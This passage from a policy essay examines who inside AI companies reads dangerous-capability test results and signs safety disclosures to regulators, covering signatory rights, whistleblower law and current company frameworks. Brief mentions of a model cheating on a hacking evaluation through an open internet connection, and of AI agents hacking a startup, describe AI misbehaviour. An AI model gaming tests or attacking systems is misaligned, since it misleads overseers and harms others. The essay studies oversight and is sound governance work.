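|---|---|---|
| Run the tests and keep the index | Evaluation team | Head of research |
| Fix the model and its safeguards | Heads of research and product | Chief executive |
| Read the findings in full | Safety officer | Chief executive, with direct access to the board's safety committee |
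| Draft the disclosure | Policy staff | Head of policy |
| Challenge the draft | A researcher who neither ran the tests nor wrote the draft | Safety officer, with a right to go to the committee |
| Check the final text and sign it | Safety officer, after checking it with a lawyer | Board's safety committee |
| Audit the process | Head of internal audit, with outside specialists | Board's safety committee |
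| Receive the audit | Board's safety committee, made up of outside directors | Full board |

The safety officer both reads the findings and signs the disclosure, because a signatory who left the reading to someone else would again depend on a summary. The officer belongs in the second line because the head of product would be signing for his own launch, and if the head of audit signed, the company would have no independent person left to audit the disclosure.

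Under this system, the company's evaluation team would list all 60 runs in its index, including the invalid one. The safety officer would read the reports and note both crossings and the open internet connection. Policy staff, who want a short system card, would write that the model did not reach the threshold "in standard testing".

The challenger gets the draft and the index, but not the safety officer's notes, so that each has to look for problems independently. The challenger follows the index to the two crossings and asks why the draft omits them. The officer has the staff add them, along with a sentence about the leak, and then signs. Meanwhile, the head of research has the connection closed and the test repeated, because fixing the problem is his job.

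A few weeks later the auditors pick this disclosure and trace it. They check whether the index matches the computing logs, whether the officer opened the reports she claimed to have read, and whether anyone changed the text after she signed. They don't need to decide whether the model is dangerous. The head of audit sends the report to the committee without letting the chief executive edit it. From 2028, the outside auditor that Illinois requires could start from the same file.

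The weak point in this allocation is the challenger, who is junior to the officer and may want a promotion from her. The right to go to the committee helps only if people use it. The auditors should therefore count how often challengers change a draft. If challengers object to nothing in 20 disclosures, the challenge has probably become a formality, though the drafts may be excellent.

### If the safety officer reports to the head of product

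Suppose a chief executive with too many direct reports moves the safety officer under the head of product. The officer keeps her title and duties and still signs the disclosures.

The head of product can keep a result out of the disclosure without ordering the officer to hide anything. She asks for computing time to repeat the invalid hacking test before the launch, and he replies that customers need the capacity and she can have it in three weeks. The company releases the model on schedule, and when the engineers repeat the test, the model crosses the threshold without cheating. The officer's disclosure was accurate when she signed it, but only because her boss had delayed the test that would have changed it.

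Under the EU Code, the company would probably lose the presumption. The listed allocation gives the monitoring job to a member of the executive management. The only one left above the safety work would be the head of product, who is barred from the job. The company could still argue that its structure was suitable, but it would have to explain how someone whose pay and computing budget depend on the head of product can monitor him. It would also have difficulty accounting for the refused request.

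The move would not break the White House Accord as written, because the company would still have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The committee might learn of the problem if the auditors looked at refused requests, but the accord does not require them to.

The best remedy is to reverse the move. If the chief executive won't, the board's safety committee should set the officer's pay, approve any decision to dismiss her and give her a computing budget that the head of product doesn't control. These measures protect her from the worst pressure, but her boss could still leave her out of the meetings where people first discuss a bad result, so she would also need a standing right to attend them.

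### If the chief executive overrules the signatory

Suppose the officer again reports to the chief executive, who cuts the two crossings from a disclosure, calling the stronger prompting "unrealistic". Under the rule proposed earlier, the chief executive must sign in the officer's place, and the board gets her objection the same day. This protects the reader more with some documents than with others.

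The omission from the EU Model Report would break the Code no matter who signed the report, because the company has to include all relevant results. The committee could resolve the disagreement by reading the Code's list of required contents. The chief executive has more freedom with the California summary, which has no such list. But a chief executive who has read the officer's objection would find it very hard to claim later that a misleading summary was an honest mistake.

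An urgent incident report can be due within 24 hours, which leaves no time for a committee to review it first. The company should therefore decide in advance that disputed facts stay in the report, marked as disputed, and that the committee can correct the report afterwards.

An override also weakens the separation the Code is meant to create. A chief executive is responsible for the whole business, including research and products, and takes over part of the monitor's job by rewriting the disclosure. The company would probably keep the presumption after one override, because the presumption depends on who holds the responsibility. But if the chief executive rewrote eight of 20 filings, the officer would hold that responsibility in name only. The head of audit should report the number of overrides to the committee every quarter, along with the original wording of each disputed passage.

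The committee must then be willing to act, which requires a chair who can hold back a filing between meetings and members who don't owe their seats to the chief executive. The accord requires an "independent committee" but does not define independence. If a company's founder is chief executive and controls the votes that elect directors, the founder could overrule the safety officer and replace the committee that objected within weeks. The officer's written objection would remain on file, where an outside auditor or a prosecutor could still find it.

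## Refusing to sign, and protection for those who object

A recorded objection helps investigators later, but an official who reads the filing sees only a signature. The official can learn something from that signature only if the officer could have refused to sign.

Suppose one draft disclosure in ten is misleading. If the safety officer signs every draft, a signed filing has a one in ten chance of being misleading. If she refuses half the misleading drafts and 2 per cent of the accurate ones, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. Almost three-quarters of the drafts she refuses are misleading, so her refusals are more informative than her signatures. But if a colleague signs the drafts she refuses, and those filings look the same to the official who receives them, the chance that any given filing is misleading returns to one in ten.

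### The Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, the night before NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger, Allan McDonald refused to sign the official form approving the launch. He directed the booster rocket project at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, and his job was to sign and submit the form, according to LAist's *Remembering Allan McDonald*.

Forecasters expected about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at launch time. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and let hot gas escape. No shuttle had flown with seals colder than 53 degrees. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed what happened that evening.

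In a telephone conference, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. A NASA manager said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break that lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

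McDonald would not sign the new recommendation, so Joseph Kilminster, a vice president above him, signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

The refusal did not delay the launch. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first written recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at NASA's Marshall centre, testified that he had decided not to report the matter to higher management. His deputy had thought the programme manager should be told.

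Because McDonald refused to sign, a Thiokol executive had to sign off on the decision instead. McDonald achieved more by speaking out afterwards. According to GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia, a NASA official glossed over the engineers' opposition in a closed hearing. McDonald raised his hand and told the commission that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees.

Kilminster had also signed the booster's certificate of flight readiness on January 9. It did not mention the O-rings, although NASA had classed them since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's booster manager had waived a launch restriction concerning them for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission found no mention of the problem in several inches of readiness paperwork. Senior managers who relied on those signatures could tell that the review process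 had been completed, but they learned nothing about the O-rings from them.

### What a signatory needs

McDonald could refuse to sign the form, but he couldn't stop it from being sent. An AI safety officer needs the right to delay a filing, perhaps for five working days, so that executives have to address her reasons for refusing before they look for someone else to sign. California lets companies set a reasonable schedule for the summaries on internal use, so they can include this delay. The right can't extend to urgent incident reports.

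She also needs access to the evidence and the means to gather more. When others on the call pressed Boisjoly to put numbers on his fear, he couldn't. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well the seals sprang back. Similarly, an officer who suspects that better prompting would push a model over a danger threshold can't show it until she gets the computing time to test it.

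The company should decide in advance that anyone who wants a sentence in a disclosure has to satisfy the officer that it is accurate. If she has to prove it false instead, she will usually fail, because the model's abilities are uncertain and its launch date is near. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that the engineers had to show the shuttle launch was unsafe, although a readiness review normally requires people to show that it is safe. Lund said he noticed this reversal only days later.

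The officer's objection must go straight to the board, because anyone in between can do what Reinartz did. He may have acted in good faith, since he testified that he heard Thiokol's first call as raising questions, though his deputy heard a recommendation to delay. If directors get the officer's own words, they don't have to rely on a manager's impression of them.

A written record matters most when memories conflict. NASA's booster manager testified that everyone had known about the O-ring concern and that the readiness records showed it. The commission checked the records and found that the seriousness of the concern had not reached the top level. When an officer refuses to sign, her record should identify the sentence she objected to, her evidence, and the person who signed instead. The regulator's copy should at least show that the usual signatory did not sign, so that the official can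 tell whether the officer approved the filing or refused to sign it.

Finally, she needs protection from dismissal. McDonald believed that refusing put his job and career at risk. Thiokol demoted him after he testified and reversed the demotion only when members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, and few objectors can expect that much help.

Outsiders can't always tell why a company dismissed someone. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a top safety executive in 2026 after she opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". If independent directors had to review the evidence before any signatory was dismissed, honest officers would be better protected, and a company with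 a genuine reason could defend its decision more easily. The same review should cover bonus cuts and transfers, which can punish signatories who keep their jobs.

### Indemnity and insurance

*Indemnity* is a company's promise to pay an officer's legal costs, and sometimes any damages or fines. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when the company can't or won't. After the SolarWinds case, a careful candidate for an officer's job will want both.

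Companies can offer this protection without removing the reason to be careful if they cover legal costs but not fines. Even an innocent officer has to pay lawyers, so covering her defence mostly removes a cost that she did nothing to deserve. A regulator fines her only after finding her at fault, and the fine barely deters her if the company pays it. Britain's financial regulators forbid firms to pay a fine imposed on a manager, or to insure against one, but allow insurance for the cost of a defence. American law has a similar limit for one penalty. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a company could not indemnify its executives against having to repay bonuses under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

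Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a company to pay the legal costs of certain senior officers, including the chief executive and finance chief, if they win their cases. Safety officers aren't on the list, so a safety officer needs that right written into her contract. The contract should also oblige the company to pay her lawyers as the case proceeds, even after it has dismissed her. Otherwise the executives she objected to could withhold the money she needs to defend herself.

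An insurer that might have to pay for a false disclosure could ask the company for the index of tests before pricing the policy. If it never asks, the policy makes signing more comfortable without making the disclosure more accurate.

### Who the whistleblower rules protect

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", which the text in AGORA defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Employees who test a model's hacking or biology capabilities should qualify, and so should a safety officer. A head of policy who only edits and signs the summary might not, because the company could argue that she writes about risk but doesn't manage it. A company that wants her protected should therefore include risk management in her job description. Outside evaluators fall outside the definition because they are not employees of the developer.

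Covered employees may take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. That list does not include Cal OES, although it receives the summaries. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects employees who report lawbreaking to any government agency, including Cal OES. Neither law lists journalists among the recipients.

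The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The safety officer who finds the two threshold crossings missing from the California summary could easily meet that test if the summary states that no thresholds were crossed. She has a weaker case if the summary is only vague, because the act doesn't set minimum contents for it.

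SB 53 protects people for disclosing information, not for refusing to sign, so an officer who declines without giving reasons might have no protection under it. If she sends her superior a page of reasons, she has made a disclosure. California's general law protects an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal, but only if taking part would break a law. Under Illinois's general law, a good-faith belief that it would is enough. In either state, she should put her reasons in writing before the deadline.

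A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send anyone who uses it a monthly update, and share the reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. The channel is too slow for a disputed filing, because a concern raised just after one quarterly round might not reach the board until after the next summary has gone out. It also gives testers limited anonymity. If only four people know about the crossings, their manager has a one in four chance of guessing who reported them.

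The remedies are stronger. An employee who sues has to show only that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for independent reasons. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), Illinois's SB 315 closely follows these rules but expressly bars private lawsuits under the act. A dismissed tester in Chicago would have to either sue under another law or persuade the attorney general to act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that employees can also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, and that the protections begin on January 1, 2027. It describes the Illinois act's anonymous reporting channel as going beyond California's approach, although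 SB 53 already requires one. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

Measure 8.3 of the EU Code uses the broader word "worker". Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against those who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, poor evaluations and a hostile workplace. But these examples are only indicators of a healthy culture, and a worker can't sue over them. The Whistleblower Directive gives firmer protection in Europe. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and extends to contractors and directors, though it may do little for a tester employed in San Francisco.

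| Rule | Signatory | Company's testers | Outside evaluators | Anonymous channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Covered if her job includes managing risk | Covered | Not covered | Required of large developers |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Required of large developers from 2027 |
| Measure 8.3 (EU Code) | Included as a worker | Included as workers | Unclear | Not expressly required; active reporting channels are an indicator |

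### Two resignations in 2026

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. He oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He resigned and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic in early October.

Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes his view that OpenAI, as it "sprints from one launch to the next", was not taking enough care. He blamed a culture that starts from optimism about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to show that models will behave safely when unobserved, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

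OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Reporter.gr's Greek account of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts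 sincere. He had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Anthropic did not immediately comment, but some of its staff did, including Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that he also said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about future superintelligence.

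Neither resignation shows that a disclosure was false. Robinson knew the safety reports as well as anyone, so his departure is a good reason to ask him about them, but the complaints Mint and NDTV Profit describe are about pace, culture and missing science. A system card could accurately describe a model he thought the company should not have built. Coxon trained models and objected to the race itself.

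The whistleblower rules would have done little to protect either man's public criticism. A magazine and a social network are not protected recipients, and a researcher who trains models may not be a covered employee. Contracts can also keep people quiet. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. The practice went back to at least 2019. It came to light in 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the departing employees, refused to sign and gave a journalist the details, and OpenAI then abandoned it.

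When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must report any disagreements over the accounts in roughly the past two years, and the former auditor must write a letter stating whether it agrees with that report. AI companies could adopt a similar rule, under which anyone who signs or leads the writing of safety disclosures would tell the board in writing, on leaving, whether any disclosure had left out or misdescribed a finding. Someone who left because of the company's culture could answer no, and the public would not have to guess whether the departure was about a disclosure.

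### Whether to stay

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who helped write the EU Code, called in October for people who put safety first to quit frontier AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with making the next model easier to ship. It acknowledges real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit laboratory he founded.

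The argument applies especially to a signatory, whose name may reassure people about a release she had no power to question. Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, accepted that safety-minded staff can lead people to trust a company more than it deserves. He joined anyway in November 2025, partly because he thought AI companies were unusually well placed to do useful things, such as credibly sharing evidence of danger. Before starting, he negotiated the right to write freely about most subjects. He also planned his finances so that he could afford to leave.

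Staying at an AI company in order to raise the alarm one day is a much weaker plan for most employees than for a properly empowered safety officer. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* gives three reasons to doubt it: companies keep key information for senior staff, an employee gets only one chance, and an alarm needs clear evidence. The officer has a right to the findings, can refuse one filing and sign the next, and can point to a particular sentence and the test result that contradicts it. If she leaves, the company may replace her with someone who refuses less often.

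Some people can do more from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explained that he was moving to METR because a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and he wanted to show that independent checks are possible. But METR can't block a company's filing, and it sees internal evidence only when the company allows it, so outside evaluators still need someone inside who will give them the full file.

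Bengio's advice is therefore right only for an officer whose refusals don't work. She should decide before taking the job what would make her leave, because each compromise will seem small when it comes. Two good reasons to leave are that the company stops showing her the raw findings, or that the board twice fails to respond when the chief executive signs in her place. In either case, her name on the next filing would mislead the people who rely on it.

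## How AI companies assign these duties now

A candidate for a safety officer's job at an AI company can use the company's published documents to check part of what it would offer. Most large developers publish a voluntary safety framework, and some publish a separate compliance document for California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Both kinds of document change often, so any description of these duties needs a date. Anthropic, for example, put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

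The documents mostly cover who approves a model for release, and say much less about who vouches for what the company discloses.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic comes closest to having an accountable officer. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, requires the company to maintain a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The post has existed since the first version of the policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

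The policy does not name the officer, but Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take the post. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator thezvi, lists the "CSO" among the people and bodies with a veto under the February 2026 version. "CSO" presumably means chief science officer, which would fit Kaplan still holding the post then.

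As chief science officer, Kaplan can understand a test report without help, and colleagues would find it hard to exclude him from a meeting. But he is also a co-founder with a strong personal interest in the company's success. If his job as chief science officer includes running research, Anthropic would also need someone else as its monitoring executive to benefit from the EU Code's presumption.

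The officer mainly reads the *Risk Report*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers every publicly available model and the riskier models that only staff use. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues check for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer then receive the draft, the colleagues' criticisms and any outside feedback.

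This is much better than a polished summary, because the report must include evaluation results for each model it covers and has the criticisms attached. But the policy does not require the officer to read the underlying test reports or any transcripts. At the invented company with 60 hacking evaluations, an officer who followed this procedure exactly would learn about the two threshold crossings only if the experts included them in the report or a colleague complained that they were missing.

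The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans to develop or release models can go ahead. The officer's other duties include approving relevant release decisions, reviewing major contracts, making sure the safety work has enough resources, and interpreting the policy when its meaning is unclear.

An officer who withholds approval should therefore be able to stop a release. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, who is more powerful.

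### Anthropic's board and Trust

After approving a Risk Report, the chief executive and the officer must promptly send the report, their decisions and the internal criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Both bodies normally learn of the decision after it has been made, but directors can at least see the objections of the company's own experts.

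The board and the Trust must both approve the report themselves if a major part of the argument for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other companies are already creating. Requiring a second approval here is sensible, because any developer with a reckless competitor could make that argument about almost any model.

The Trust gained more powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic. It can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The company must also brief it regularly.

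Outside review is otherwise compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out too much. Reviewers get a nearly unredacted report and may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They publish their own commentary, which must cover whether the redactions were reasonable.

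The reviewers have 30 days, and the company can send them the report as late as a week after the board and the Trust receive it, so their full review can arrive weeks after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. Anthropic intends to work towards having these reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, but has not promised this.

Anthropic also shares the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees. That may be the policy's best protection against omissions, since a tester who knows about two crossings can check whether the report includes them. In most companies the tester would never see the document. Staff can take a suspected breach of the policy to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer to a director.

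About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm does not review the substance of the decisions, so it could confirm that the officer approved a report without checking whether the report was right.

Outside evaluators embedded in a company, with access like an employee's, could open files that nobody had thought to mention. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators after committing to give them such access. Earlier reviewers had to rely on what the company handed over. For a review of a 2025 pilot report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

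None of this makes the officer answerable for what Anthropic tells a government. The policy leaves legal requirements to separate documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published for California. The duties it lists for the officer do not include checking or signing the quarterly summaries or an EU Model Report. The policy's approval procedure covers Risk Reports but not the system cards released with each model. Anthropic could add those documents to the officer's duties in a paragraph, and the current officer already has most of the necessary powers.

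### OpenAI's group, executives and committee

OpenAI divides the work among an advisory group, its executives and a committee of the board. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs.

The Decoder reported when that version came out that the group advises management, which makes the decisions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice.

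The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recommends giving OpenAI's safety advisory group a veto over releases by ending management's power to overrule it. Telling the board and the regulator whenever management overrules the group would do more to make disclosures accurate. An official who reads that OpenAI judged a risk acceptable would want to know whether the group had disagreed.

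OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee formed in May 2024, can delay a release until the company resolves a safety concern, according to a February update by OpenAI (2025). The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained a requirement that directors of the new corporation consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring. A director therefore could not lawfully justify a risky launch by its profits.

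OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post dated November 18, describes how the company judges whether a model's protections are sufficient at each stage, from training to public release. A model needs a safety review to reach the next stage. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" means that nobody has to consult either of them, and the committee can't delay something it doesn't know about.

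OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, covers the company's legal duties. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, overseen by its own directors, responsible for complying with the EU Code. The framework does not identify anyone at either company who has to read the test reports.

The framework lists several senior staff who may propose changes to it, including the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The legal department manages those changes, and the board committee and the Irish directors see the important ones.

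OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons. That record would be very useful to a regulator. If the reasons depended on the model never having internet access, for example, a regulator who discovered an open connection would immediately know that the company had to reassess the risks. Here too, the framework does not specify who signs the record or who confirms that the Model Report matches it.

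OpenAI's reporting lines changed in the summer of 2026. *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that safety leader Johannes Heidecke left soon after the release of GPT-5.6 and that Saachi Jain took over temporarily. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the reorganization would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

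Chen's reason is good, because a safety engineer who joins at the design stage can check that a test network is sealed before anyone uses it. But the head of safety now reports to someone who is also responsible for research, which creates much the same conflict as the hypothetical officer had under the head of product.

Glaese has been willing to hold up research at least once. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework with stricter safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese telling reporters that staff could not proceed with training runs until they met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes". Few people would have objected within weeks of a public disaster. Holding up research in a quiet month, with a launch date approaching, would be a harder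 test of the arrangement.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework allowed Google to make a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability generally available only after the appropriate corporate body found the safety case adequate. It named several internal councils as examples of such bodies. Google has since expanded the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer.

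Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, product and research staff reviewed the remaining risk before an unnamed leadership team approved the model or asked for more work. Meta has since published a more detailed framework. In its index, the Future of Life Institute recommends that Meta set up a way to audit compliance with the newer framework. The institute also finds Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. Testers who saw that enforcement may hesitate to report that a result is missing.

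Microsoft's February 2025 framework comes closer to identifying who decides. The executives in charge of its AI governance programme receive the capability assessments with a recommendation and decide whether to release the model. They can delegate this decision, so someone more junior may make it. The framework also comes under the internal audit and board oversight that Microsoft already has as a large listed company, and that a young laboratory would have to build.

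In 2025, xAI planned to designate "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision. Without such a procedure, a risk owner could correctly report that a model had crossed a threshold, and no rule would require anyone to delay the launch.

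### Who does what

In the table, "not stated" means the company's public document does not assign the task. A dash means it is unresolved whether the document does. The dates are those of the documents used for each row.

| Company | Runs evaluations | Receives the full results | Recommends | Decides on release | Vouches to government | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts, with outsiders as appropriate | Not stated; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer get the Risk Report and criticisms | Not stated; internal experts draft the assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and Trust must also approve the Risk Report | Not stated in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Internal reviews; yearly outside review of procedure |
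| OpenAI (April 2025, May and November 2026) | OpenAI, sometimes with outside evaluators | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can delay | No person stated; two OpenAI companies are responsible for compliance | Outside audits of security; none stated for safety disclosures |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025, July 2026) | Company testers | — | — | Internal councils; unclear who can halt a release independently, according to Future of Life Institute | — | Independent audit recommended by Future of Life Institute |
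| Meta (February 2025, July 2026) | Company testers | — | Research and product staff review the risk | A leadership team | — | Auditing recommended by Future of Life Institute |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Company testers | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates, get the assessments | Staff who prepare the assessment | The same executives or delegates | — | Internal audit |
| xAI (2025, July 2026) | Company testers | — | — | No procedure links thresholds to release, according to Future of Life Institute | — | — |

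The table's fullest column is the one on testers, followed by the one on release decisions. No company in the table publicly names a person who vouches to a government for its evaluation findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed documents, but the public versions also omit who must see the complete results.

### A study of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) suggests that these gaps were normal. The researchers, from the risk-management group SaferAI, scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that work.

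The researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, making 780 judgments in all. For each one, they gave a percentage, quoted the relevant passage, explained the score and suggested an improvement. A score of 75 per cent means that a framework mostly meets the criterion. It does not measure how safe the company is.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. These scores are low, though the researchers say that may be natural in a field much younger than aviation.

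Anthropic scored 75 per cent on whether it has a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 25 per cent each. The other eight companies scored 0 per cent, which was also the median. Seven of the twelve scored 0 per cent on internal audit. Cohere was above the median on the risk officer measure, but no company did worse overall, so one such score is a poor guide to a company's overall result.

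Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 51 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median score was 20 per cent. It would score only 28 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk, because no company does this well.

The gap between the best practice and the median was widest in governance. The researchers suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while the science of measuring AI risk is still developing. If that is right, most companies have a poor excuse for lacking a risk officer or an auditor, since appointing one doesn't require a research breakthrough.

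The researchers scored written commitments, which they acknowledge may not match practice. A company with an excellent risk officer would score 0 per cent if its framework didn't mention the role, and a company that promised to appoint an officer could score well even if it left the post empty. Scoring also involves judgment, and another team might have given Anthropic's officer 50 or 90 per cent.

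### What changed by the summer of 2026

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index uses later evidence, up to June 3, 2026. It covers nine companies, but not Microsoft. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, some of which cover conduct as well as documents. The letter grades can't be compared directly with the earlier percentages.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | Overall | Overall in the previous edition |
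|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |

As legal deadlines approached in California and Europe, all five companies published fuller frameworks, either new or updated. This is some evidence that the laws worked, since having to publish a framework gives a company a reason to improve it. But the Future of Life Institute found that some still lacked clear decision authority and independent audits, two of the weaknesses in the earlier study.

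In July 2026, Anthropic's risk officer still had no clear equivalent at its two closest rivals, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind was being told that month to appoint one, and OpenAI's compliance framework from May does not assign the job to any single officer.

The officer's job at Anthropic had meanwhile changed. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The version in force since February 2026 separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following on its own. Thezvi called this version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The reviewers criticised several leading companies for weakening promises to pause development when a model becomes too dangerous.

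Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that paused alone might leave AI development to careless ones. An officer can only enforce the promises in the policy. Under the new policy, the officer has fewer fixed limits to enforce but more disclosure to oversee, because the company must state openly when it considers a risk significant. That is partly an improvement for someone mainly concerned about the gap between findings and disclosures.

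The audit entries may soon be out of date because every company in the first table except Microsoft signed the White House Accord and is due to hire an outside auditor by the end of December.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

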